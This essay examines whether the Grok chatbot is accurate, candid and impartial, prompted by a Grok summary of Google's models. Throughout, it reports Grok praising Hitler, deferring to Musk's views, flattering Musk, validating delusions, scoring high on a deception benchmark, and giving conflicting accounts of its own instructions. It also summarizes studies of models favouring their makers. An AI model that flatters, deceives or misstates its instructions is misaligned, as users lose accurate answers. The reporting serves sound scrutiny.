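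Searches turned up no factual accuracy score for Grok 4.7, the newest version found, possibly in part because of how the company markets its recent models. Musk repeated his "truth-seeking" pitch for Grok 4.5, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the company was marketing it mainly for coding and agentic work.

### Eight statements in one answer

A chatbot can be right about most individual facts and still make a mistake in many of its answers. Suppose Grok's summary contained eight checkable statements, such as release dates, prices and benchmark scores. If each statement has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. About one such summary in three would contain an error.

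| Chance that each statement is right | Chance that all eight are right | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 57% |
| 93% | 56% | 44% |
| 95% | 66% | 34% |
| 99% | 92% | 8% |

The calculation also helps interpret Forum AI's results. If each of Grok's answers in that test had contained eight statements, errors in 43% of the answers would mean that about 93% of the individual statements were right, compared with about 99% for ChatGPT. The real answers varied in length, and longer answers have more chances to include an error, so brevity is one advantage of a reply on X.

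Errors are rarely independent. If Grok took every price from one outdated page, several statements would be wrong together, and if it used Google's current price list, they would probably all be right. When errors cluster, more summaries are entirely correct, but the flawed ones contain more mistakes. At the extreme, if the eight statements are always right or wrong together, the chance of an entirely correct summary rises to 95%.

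If every statement in the summary Pichai praised was correct, that would show that Grok could find and combine facts about Google's models on that occasion, even about one that was a day old. It would reveal little about how often Grok makes mistakes, because a chatbot that gets only 90% of statements right would still produce a perfect summary of that length 43% of the time. Someone who initially thought Grok's accuracy was equally likely to be 90% or 99% should, after seeing one perfect summary, put the chance of 99% at only 68%. To be reasonably confident that Grok is wrong less than 5% of the time, a tester would need to see about 59 independent statements in a row without an error. Likewise, one mistake in the summary would not have shown that Grok was generally unreliable.

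Those calculations also assume a randomly chosen answer. Pichai was responding to a summary he liked, and a chief executive is less likely to praise an answer that gets his company's products wrong. The news site Indicator, which tracks the posts that users most often ask Grok to check, wrote that Grok's assessments may be more right than wrong across many posts, but strongly advised against trusting it for a single check of fast-moving news.

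## Candour: does Grok say what its owner would not like?

An answer can be accurate without being candid, because candour also requires saying what the listener or the speaker's owner would not welcome. A summary of Google's models on 13 November could have given every price and release date correctly but left out that Carbon was slow, and a reader checking each line would have found no mistake. A test of candour therefore has to consider what an answer leaves out and who would welcome the omission.

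A blunt answer is short and firm, with few qualifications, but it may be false, and it may be exactly what the listener hoped to hear. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please someone, usually the user, at the expense of the truth, though a chatbot can also flatter its owner. A chatbot that firmly confirms what its user already believes is both blunt and sycophantic, so bluntness doesn't reliably show that a chatbot isn't flattering someone, though people often assume it does.

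### A blunt answer about "stolen land"

In late February 2026 Musk boasted on X that the new Grok 4.20 was the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when someone asks whether America is on stolen land. According to *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026), his screenshots showed Grok answering "No", ChatGPT giving "yes" as its short answer and Gemini calling the matter complex. Miller wrote that Claude ultimately answered "yes", while Landymore, in *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn’t Built on Stolen Land*, wrote that Claude called the question contested and presented both sides.

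Grok explained its "No" more than the boast suggested. In the full sentence, which Landymore quotes, Grok wrote that the United States is "not simply" on stolen land, and went on to argue that the phrase oversimplifies a long history of treaties, warfare and migration. By saying "simply", Grok conceded part of the point. When Landymore's outlet, Futurism, asked Grok about the subject, the chatbot replied that the country was largely built on Indigenous land, much of it acquired in ways that many historians and legal scholars describe as theft.

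Whether the land was "stolen" depends partly on what the word means and on which treaties and wars a person has in mind, so a qualified answer may be more accurate than a firm one. The firm answer also doesn't show candour toward Grok's owner, because Musk was delighted with it. He also shared a post in which someone demanded a yes-or-no answer on whether President Donald Trump is racist. Grok answered "No" and the other three chatbots declined to choose. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok delivered "unfiltered, evidence-based answers". These answers may have annoyed many users, but they don't show whether Grok will say things Musk dislikes.

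An earlier incident shows how instructions to be blunt can contribute to sycophancy. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said an update the night before had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI blamed three of them, which told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these instructions, Grok reinforced whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hatred.

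Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Czopek also points to a change xAI made to Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, which told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company's apology didn't list that line among the causes. But both Czopek's account and the company's involve an instruction to be less careful about giving offense, and according to the company, this led Grok to echo its users.

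### Google's AI criticizes Google

In September 2026 the technology site New Atlas published *Google AI turns on its maker in a brutally candid interview* (Thompson, 2026), a long conversation in which Google's AI criticized Google. Thompson had asked the AI for ten paragraphs about a product and kept getting one, then began to interview it about its failings. The AI said that Google cut corners to save on computing and that corporate caution had "lobotomized" the system. When Thompson called it the Temu of AI, after the discount shopping site, it called this a "perfect analogy" and listed reasons.

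The AI's apparent candour toward its owner may simply have been agreement with its questioner. Thompson's questions already contained the verdict, and the AI supplied reasons for it each time. A language model writes each answer as a continuation of the conversation, and companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which can reward agreement.

Several details of the conversation support this explanation. The AI described its internal workings at length, including filters that favored brevity and caps on its computing budget, although a language model cannot normally inspect its own code or its maker's accounts. It cited a research paper for one technical explanation, but Thompson found that the link did not work. When Thompson asked it to stop being so agreeable, it said it was "entirely detached from any automated politeness" and repeated the same criticisms. Near the end, it also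 agreed with Thompson that an unedited transcript would give it the honesty it deserved.

Some of the criticism was probably true, since Thompson had seen the AI ignore a simple request about length. But the conversation can't show whether the AI would have volunteered any of this to an admirer. A second conversation that opened with praise would be a useful comparison. If the AI then explained why Google's approach was excellent, its self-criticism would be weak evidence of its candour.

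The same problem affects other confessions. Shalev (2026), in *THREE AIs ADMIT ON AIR THEY PROTECT THEIR MAKERS*, got Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to admit on a live panel that they lean toward the companies that built them. ChatGPT called one of its answers "a dodge in effect", but only after Shalev had described that answer as corporate.

Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested how readily eleven models, including some from Google, agree with people who ask for advice or ask whether they have behaved badly. The models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than human respondents did, according to grandeaihub-digest's *Stanford Researchers Quantify How AI Flattery Warps Moral Judgment* (2026). Grok's maker was not among the developers listed.

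Grok's summary could have followed its questioner in the same way if the user asked for faults in Google's models.

### When Grok criticized Musk

Grok has often made unwelcome statements about its owner, Elon Musk. In January 2025, users demanded a yes or no on whether Musk was a good person, and Grok answered "no". Morris (2025), in *Is Elon Musk a good person?*, reports that its reasons ranged from the spread of misinformation to labor practices at his companies. The following month, Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, tried prompts that other users had used to get criticism of Musk. Grok replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation" through his large following and his habit of making unverified claims, but that he was not the leader of some grand scheme.

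These answers are better evidence of candour than the one about stolen land, because they could embarrass Musk, who controls the company. But the objection about Google's AI applies to them too. People who press a chatbot for a straight answer about Musk's honesty often expect a harsh one, so a model that tells users what they expect to hear can seem candid about its owner. Grok's qualification about the grand scheme suggests that it was doing more than agreeing, but a few conversations aren't enough to be sure.

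Musk did not always welcome Grok's independence. Czopek reported that by early July 2025 Musk had spent weeks promising to overhaul the chatbot, which he accused of "parroting legacy media". In June he asked X users for statements that were politically incorrect but true, to use in training. The replies included the false claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Musk also worked on Grok's instructions himself, so he could change how it answers questions about him. After the antisemitic replies in July, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).

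### Changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025 somebody at xAI did make such a change, instructing Grok to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction when they asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and had it show its reasoning. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer and co-founder, confirmed the change on 23 February. He said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made it without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

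An instruction like this can make a chatbot less candid without making it say anything false. Grok could still have summarized the remaining sources accurately. But it would have left out Musk because it had discarded the evidence against him, and a reader who saw only the answer could not have noticed.

In May 2025, Grok began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball salaries or the name of HBO's streaming service. Musk had been promoting these claims, and Czopek notes that there is no evidence South Africa has sponsored or organized killings of white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed a change made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee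 for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* reports that the company said the change violated its policies but did not disclose who made it or how.

Even then, Grok didn't just repeat Musk's position. In the reply about baseball that Czopek quotes, it called the claim highly debated and said South African courts and officials had dismissed it as "imagined".

Grok also gave conflicting accounts of its instructions. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, but elsewhere it said that its system prompt required it to accept the claim as real. A chatbot's statements about its own instructions are weak evidence, whether or not they favour the company that made it.

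After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok around the clock. IT-Online reported that the company invited the public to comment on every change to the prompts. This made xAI more open. An instruction to protect Musk is much riskier for a company when anyone can read it, and the February instruction lasted only until users discovered it. But the published copy is useful only if it matches the prompt in use, and in July it was incomplete.

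### Deference without an instruction

Publishing a model's prompts can't reveal habits it learned in training. Within two days of Grok 4's release on 9 July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. When he demanded a one-word answer on which side it supported, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that Grok did the same on abortion and immigration, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

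The system prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides and didn't mention Musk. In an explanation Willison quoted, xAI said that Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but, because it knew xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. The company then added a line to the prompt requiring Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

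As evidence about Grok's candour, this episode is more troubling than the February instruction. An instruction has an author and a date, and a company can delete it. Grok 4 deferred to its owner because of what it had inferred about its own position, and it did so on contested subjects, where candour matters most. The searches were at least visible in the log of its reasoning. A model that had absorbed Musk's views in training could have given the same answers without searching.

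In November 2025, days after xAI released Grok 4.1, the chatbot began to flatter Musk. It told users that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, and that it would have picked him over the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 football draft. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* doubted this because many of the questions were straightforward, such as who the greatest person in modern history was. The posts disappeared from X, and the company didn't explain why.

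Grok already had a weakness that users could exploit, though some were surely trying to provoke silly answers and had good reason to keep asking once the joke spread. According to Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*, xAI responded by limiting Grok's use of older posts by Musk and the company as sources. This resembles the remedy it tried in July, which suggests that the earlier fix had not fully worked. The flattery was so exaggerated that it embarrassed Musk. Milder flattery, such as leaving out one of three criticisms, would probably have gone unnoticed.

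### Measurements of sycophancy

The company's own tests also found that Grok 4.1 was more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score was 0.19 when it reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it didn't, roughly triple the previous model's 0.07, according to Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*.

xAI also tested whether the model lied. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as knowingly making false statements that others are supposed to believe. The company measured it with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions designed to separate honesty from accuracy. MASK compares what a model states under neutral conditions with what it states when the situation gives it a reason to lie. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is inaccurate but honest.

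The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported that the deception rate on the MASK benchmark rose from 0.43 for Grok 4 to 0.49 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 0.46 without it. So Grok 4.1 lied in nearly half of the test cases. The rate rose even though xAI had trained the new model to be honest and reported that such training reduces deception. It should be much lower in ordinary conversation, because MASK pressures models to lie.

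Outside researchers found a more serious form of the same weakness. In April, The Guardian (2026) reported on a City University of New York and King's College London study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions. Grok 4.1 was "extremely validating" and often added new material to the delusion. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were much better at refusing to go along or redirecting the user.

Grok 4.1 was a year old at the time of the exchange, so these results may not apply to the model that wrote the summary. SpaceXAI has kept testing for the problem, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* both have sections on sycophancy and on a revised version of MASK. Even a perfect score on sycophancy toward users would leave open how Grok treats Musk, because a chatbot could readily correct its users and still protect its owner.

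### Google as a test of candour

Frankness about Google's products was a weak test of Grok's candour because it carried almost no risk for Grok's maker. Criticism would have been aimed at a competitor, and praise might have lost Grok a few users at most. Musk had also publicly called Gemini 4 Carbon "impressive", so praise for Google's models would have matched his stated view. If Grok still looked up Musk's posts before giving an opinion, it could have written the same compliment.

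Grok's summary of Google's models is only weak evidence that Grok is candid, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Grok is candid and that it protects its owner. Suppose also that a candid Grok would describe Google's models frankly 90% of the time, and an owner-protecting Grok 80% of the time, since it has little reason to hold back. One frank summary should then raise that person's estimate that Grok is candid from 50% to 53%. If Grok instead gave a frank answer that embarrassed Musk, which a candid Grok would still do 90% of the time but an owner-protecting Grok only 20%, the estimate should rise from 50% to 82%. The percentages are invented, but the first result stays close to 50% whenever both kinds of chatbot are about equally likely to give a frank summary.

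Grok had faced a harder test five days before the exchange, on 8 November, when Musk replied to a meme about slavery and "white guilt" and asked Grok whether its claims were true. Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, reports that Grok called them "mostly accurate". Landymore considered the meme racist and thought it played down the Atlantic slave trade. Another user then asked Grok to confirm that Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered "Yes" and quoted the account's posts, including one that said being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment". It added that Musk had replied to the account and shared its posts several times before.

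That answer could embarrass Grok's owner on his own network, and it included evidence that readers could check. If the quotations are genuine, the answer is a much better sign of candour than anything Grok could have written about Gemini. But Musk and the other user each seem to have received the answer they hoped for. To find out whether Grok was being candid or telling its questioners what they wanted to hear, someone would have to ask both questions again in neutral words, from accounts with no known opinion of Musk.

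## Impartiality: can a chatbot judge its maker's rivals?

In November 2026, Google and SpaceX, which owns Grok's maker, were selling AI models to the same programmers and businesses. Grok's summary of Gemini, however frank, therefore came from a competitor's product.

### Where Grok stood

Grok had spent much of the year behind its rivals. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. In August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, and Musk addressed Cursor's staff. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relayed The Information's account, which came from five anonymous insiders. Musk reportedly said that xAI had "fallen behind", that Grok did not lead its market and that it desperately needed to catch up.

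Grok had just improved a great deal. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index on 12 August, 23 points more than Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). It was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Anthropic models, which scored 63 and 62. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported that Musk predicted Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", but also quoted a portfolio manager who didn't think Musk's company had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

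The prediction had not come true by late October, at least on this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the new version of its index on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so no Grok model can have scored higher than 50. Gemini 4 Carbon reached 59 a day later. The 61 from August was on an older version of the index, so it doesn't show that Grok had become worse. Grok 4.7 remained ahead of Carbon on the test of office work, but Google's best model was ahead of Grok's overall on 13 November.

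Google was also competing with Grok on price. Grok 4.6 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens at its release, much less than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A job with 2 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens would cost $6.40 on Grok 4.6 and $6 on Hydrogen. Google had released this close rival to Grok's cheap models the day before Grok described it.

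### Two kinds of self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or its maker's products, above equally good alternatives. For example, a model shows self-preference if it grades unsigned essays and gives undeservedly high marks to the ones it wrote, or if it reads two equally good product descriptions and recommends the one with its maker's name on it.

A model can favor its own writing without favoring its maker's brand, or the reverse. Brand bias is the greater concern here because Grok was summarizing Google's models, not comparing its own writing with anyone else's. But most of the early research was about bias toward a model's own text, because AI companies and researchers often use one model to grade the answers of others.

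### Favoring its own text

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues showed that language models could recognize news summaries they had written and tended to favor them. One proposed explanation for the preference is that models rate a summary higher because they recognize it as their own, possibly from its wording and layout.

A model might also favor its own writing because that writing is predictable to it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can also measure how predictable a finished text is. Researchers say that predictable text has low perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues found that models used as judges rated such text higher than people did. A model's own writing is usually very predictable to that model, so this tendency would raise its rating even if the model didn't recognize the writing as its own.

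*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes both of those earlier studies and reports a large test of recent models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did.

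When the researchers repeated part of the test with the names showing, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. If the judges were deliberately supporting their own side, the names should have made it stronger. The preference for their own text therefore came mostly from the text itself, perhaps its style or the kind of evidence it used.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so self-preference alone doesn't prove bias. Claude Opus 5 placed its answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges usually put it near the top too. To account for this, Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed only the judge. The table shows what their published averages imply for three of the models, with 1 as the best place and 8 as the worst.

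| Model | Average place given by the other judges | Average place given by itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.7 |

Sol ranked its own middling answers among the best. Qwen usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did, so a simple count of wins would not have shown that it favored itself.

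Other researchers have controlled for quality differently. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with reference judgments that stand in for their true quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model may pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it to judge. It therefore checks how often the model picks an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess over that rate as self-preference.

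Ansari and colleagues did not test Grok, so their study does not show whether Grok favors its own text. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Grok 4.5, on 178 real requests from users of a scientific research tool. Three models then scored the work without being told which model had done it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but two of the three judges put Claude Opus 5 first, so the choice of judge can change which model wins even when the names are hidden.

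### Favoring its maker's brand

A model can favor its maker's brand only if it has some information about who made it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) discovered by accident how much this matters in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each. On OpenAI's public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with the pleasant words and Gemini's with the unpleasant ones about 98% of the time. Through the API, the figure was 53%, close to chance.

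The difference appeared to come from the system prompt. The website's prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, while the API had no such line. When the researchers added one, the preference for GPT returned, at 94%. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favored GPT only 0.2% of the time. The model favored whichever identity it had been given, along with that identity's company and, less consistently, its chief executive. GPT-4o still favored Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman when told it was ChatGPT, possibly because Pichai had the better reputation in its training data.

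Word lists exaggerate what happens in practice. In a mock business decision, GPT-4o rated security software that ran on GPT at 5.74 out of 7 and the same software running on Gemini at 5.62. When researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version at 5.60 and the Gemini version at 5.88. These shifts are small but could change a close decision, and telling the model to be neutral barely reduced them.

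Grok was not among the models in those experiments, but it has received the same kind of cue. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a system prompt for Grok 4 that begins by stating that the model is Grok 4 and that xAI built it, then explains how to answer questions about xAI's products. This is ordinary, since a chatbot needs its own name to answer basic questions. The prompt behind the bot on X in November 2026 may have been different.

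The best direct evidence on Grok comes from *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026). The researchers collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. They asked in 25 ways, from requesting a summary to asking whether to boycott the company. Other models then graded how favorable each answer was to the company in the story.

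Finke and Casper measured how much more favorably each company's models treated bad news about that company. They adjusted for how favorable each model was in general and how bad each scandal was. A score of 1 would mean that the models were always as favorable as possible about their maker and as unfavorable as possible about everyone else.

| Company | Partiality toward itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
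| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The last three scores are too close to zero to be evidence of bias. xAI's score was the highest of the seven and about four times OpenAI's. It corresponds to roughly 0.6 points on the graders' five-point scale, a difference a user would be unlikely to notice in a single answer.

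In one case, Finke and Casper gave Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok searching for Musk's opinions before answering, and asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI. Grok answered that no changes were needed and called the company's openness and quick response "net positive signals". The researchers chose this example because it was unusually favorable to xAI.

Their results show that Grok tends to go easier on its own maker, not that it is unfair to Google. At each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model tested was the least partial or tied for least partial. Grok 4.20 scored 0.183 and Grok 4.3 scored 0.130. This may be real progress, or newer models may be better at detecting that they are being tested. Grok 4.7 came out too late for the study.

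Nobody outside the companies knows what causes the partiality. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or might do so accidentally, for instance by training them on employees' writing, which probably speaks well of the company. They also consider whether a model that can identify its maker might come to favor it without being trained to.

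Google, at least, seems unlikely to have deliberately made its models promote everything it sells. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. If Grok likewise favors itself rather than its maker's other products, its bias would be most likely to appear when someone asks it to compare itself with Gemini, and less likely in a summary that covers only Google's models.

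### Swapping the names

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's name affects coding agents' judgments. They took four answers to each question, all written by the same model, and randomly labeled them with the names of two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. An impartial judge would choose each name 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer labeled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labeled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex treated the two names equally on the proofs but leaned toward GPT-4o on a set of general questions.

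A reader could run a similar test on Grok with specification sheets for Grok 4.7 and a Gemini 4 model. Both sheets should list the same details, such as price, speed, benchmark scores and hallucination rate, in the same order. The reader would make three versions of the pair, one with the true names, one with the names swapped and one with no names, and ask Grok each time which model is better for a particular job. Each trial needs a new conversation, with web search off so that Grok can't look the models up. Half the trials should show the Gemini sheet first, because the order of the options sometimes influences a model's answer.

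If Grok ranks its maker's model first in 70% of trials with true names and in 50% without names, the label accounts for 20 percentage points. The swapped version checks this result. If the label alone causes the difference, the sheet with Grok's name should still win about 70% of the time, even though it now describes Gemini.

| Version | Grok's real sheet wins | Sheet labeled "Grok" wins |
|---|---|---|
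| True names | 70% | 70% |
| No names | 50% | no label |
| Swapped names | 30% | 70% |

A result closer to 50% with swapped names could mean that Grok detected the mismatch between the names and the numbers. The numbers can also spoil the version without names, because a model that learned Gemini's prices in training could identify the sheet from them. Rounding the figures would help.

With 100 trials of each version, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With only 20 trials of each, the margin would be about 30 points, and the same difference could easily be chance. Using several pairs of sheets would also help, since 100 trials with one pair show only how Grok treats that pair.

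### Reputation or loyalty?

A 20-point label effect would still not prove that Grok was loyal to its maker, because models also learn the reputations of names from the internet. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude choose the best of three blog posts, one written by each model. The posts were shown with true names, false names or no names. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time when they were unlabeled but only 11% of the time when they were correctly labeled. Posts labeled "Claude" were more likely to be chosen and posts labeled "Gemini" less likely, often regardless of which model was judging.

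*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) argues that the use of real model names in that experiment makes it impossible to separate self-preference from reputation. Fame may also have an effect. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that when skincare products looked identical, models recommended the well-known brand every time. Google's fame could therefore hide a bias in Grok's favor. If loyalty moved Grok 10 points toward its maker and fame moved it 10 points toward Google, the test would show no label effect.

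The reader can largely solve this by giving the same sheets to chatbots from companies with no stake in the comparison, such as ChatGPT and Claude. If the name "Grok" moves them by 12 points on average, reputation probably explains 12 of Grok's 20 points and the other 8 are specific to Grok. If it moves them by 20, there is no sign of self-preference.

### What the test would miss

When a tester gives Grok a specification sheet, the tester has already chosen the facts. On 13 November, Grok had to choose them itself, which can introduce bias. Betley and colleagues found a clear example of this when they asked Claude Fable 5 for research papers relevant to leaving an interesting job for a better-paid one. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more interesting, which supports taking the new job. The model cited that paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from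 Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

A reader could check Grok's answers for this kind of selection by asking it, in the same words, to summarize Google's models and then SpaceX's, and counting the strengths and weaknesses in each summary. The counts need not match, because the two companies' models differ. A long list of Google's faults beside a short list of Grok's would be suspicious only if independent tests had found a similar number of faults in both.

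Another limitation of the name-swapping test is that its baseline, Grok's choices without names, may not be neutral. If training has led Grok to favor qualities that its maker's models happen to have, Grok will choose its maker's sheet with or without the name, and the test will show no bias. A test through the API also may not predict how the bot behaves on X, as the experience with GPT-4o showed.

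Blind comparison by people can help provide a baseline for measuring a chatbot's bias. Public voting sites show a user two answers to the same question and reveal which models wrote them only after the user has voted. Most voters have no stake in either company, and they can judge the models on their own tasks instead of on a list of specifications. If voters prefer Gemini's answers to Grok's 60% of the time, and Grok, also without seeing the names, prefers its maker's answers 60% of the time on the same questions, then Grok's judgments differ from the voters'.

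People have biases too, and they can't easily check a technical answer. Parikh cites research showing that human raters reward assertive answers, which would favor a chatbot with a reputation for straight talk. Experts are better judges but slow and expensive. Ansari and colleagues published before finishing their own blind review by doctors, so their study shows that the models disagreed about whose answers were best, but not which model was right.

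## What praise between rivals shows

Unlike voters in blind comparisons, Pichai and Musk knew whose product they were praising on 13 November. They had also been complimenting each other's companies on X for more than a year, so their remarks may partly reflect that habit.

### Compliments since July 2025

| Date | Compliment | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | Pichai on Grok 4 | "Congrats on the launch, impressive progress!" |
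| 24 July 2025 | Musk on Alphabet's quarterly results | "Impressive" |
| By 18 November 2025 | Pichai on Grok 4.1 | Unknown |
| 18 November 2025 | Musk on Gemini 3 | "Congrats" |
| By 29 October 2026 | Musk on Gemini 4 Carbon | "Impressive" |
| 13 November 2026 | Pichai on Grok's summary | Unknown |
| By 25 November 2026 | Musk on Gemini 4 Neon | "Impressive work by Google" |
| By 5 December 2026 | Musk on Neon's 100 trillion tokens | Unknown |

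Musk replied to Pichai's compliment on Grok 4 with "thanks" and a folded-hands emoji, according to Telecom Live's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai lauds Elon Musk on Grok 4 launch*. Two days before Pichai's post, Grok had praised Hitler on X, and soon after the post, users discovered that the new model searched for Musk's opinions. Pichai congratulated a competitor on a launch but did not endorse the chatbot's behavior.

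PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Musk wrote "Impressive" about the earnings later that month. It also listed a message from Pichai about a mathematics competition as praise for Musk, but in the post it quotes, Pichai congratulates Google's DeepMind team. There is therefore slightly less evidence of praise between the two men than some of the coverage suggests.

In November 2025, Google and xAI released models within about a day of each other, and each executive congratulated the other. LatestLY's *Sundar Pichai Congratulates Elon Musk As xAI Rolls Out Grok 4.1* (2025) reported Pichai's message without quoting it. Pichai announced Gemini 3 with one word, "Geminiii", and Musk replied within an hour. Some X users took the reply as camaraderie, and one predicted that Musk would eventually have to work with Google, according to NDTV's *Google Launches Gemini 3* and Storyboard18.

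Pudhari News' *Gemini 4 Carbon* and Jagran both reported that when Musk called Carbon "impressive" in October 2026, it was Pichai who sent the folded hands emoji. Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, called Musk's AI company SpaceXSI, which supports the newsletter's use of that name earlier in the month.

The two compliments on Neon were about how many people were using it. Pichai said in a November update that daily processing on Antigravity, Google's coding platform, had grown 82% compared with the previous model, according to an Arabic report from وكالة خبر للأنباء, *جوجل تقتحم سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي بنموذج Gemini 4 Neon وإشادة استثنائية* (2026). In December he announced that Neon had reached 100 trillion tokens 50% faster than any earlier Google model, and that paid subscriptions to Google AI Ultra had more than doubled since Gemini 4 first came out. Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu news outlet, reported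 that Musk praised this milestone too, although some of those subscribers might otherwise have paid for Grok.

Musk conceded far more to another competitor. In July 2026 he said of Anthropic, "I was clearly wrong", and added that no company had released a model as good as its Mythos and Fable, according to *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026). His statement covered his own company too, and it came only a month after SpaceX had sold shares to the public. In the replies to Google that reporters quoted, he doesn't compare a Google model with Grok. Also in July, Musk supported a proposal on AI standards by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, but he was agreeing about policy, not judging a product.

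### Cheap talk and costly signals

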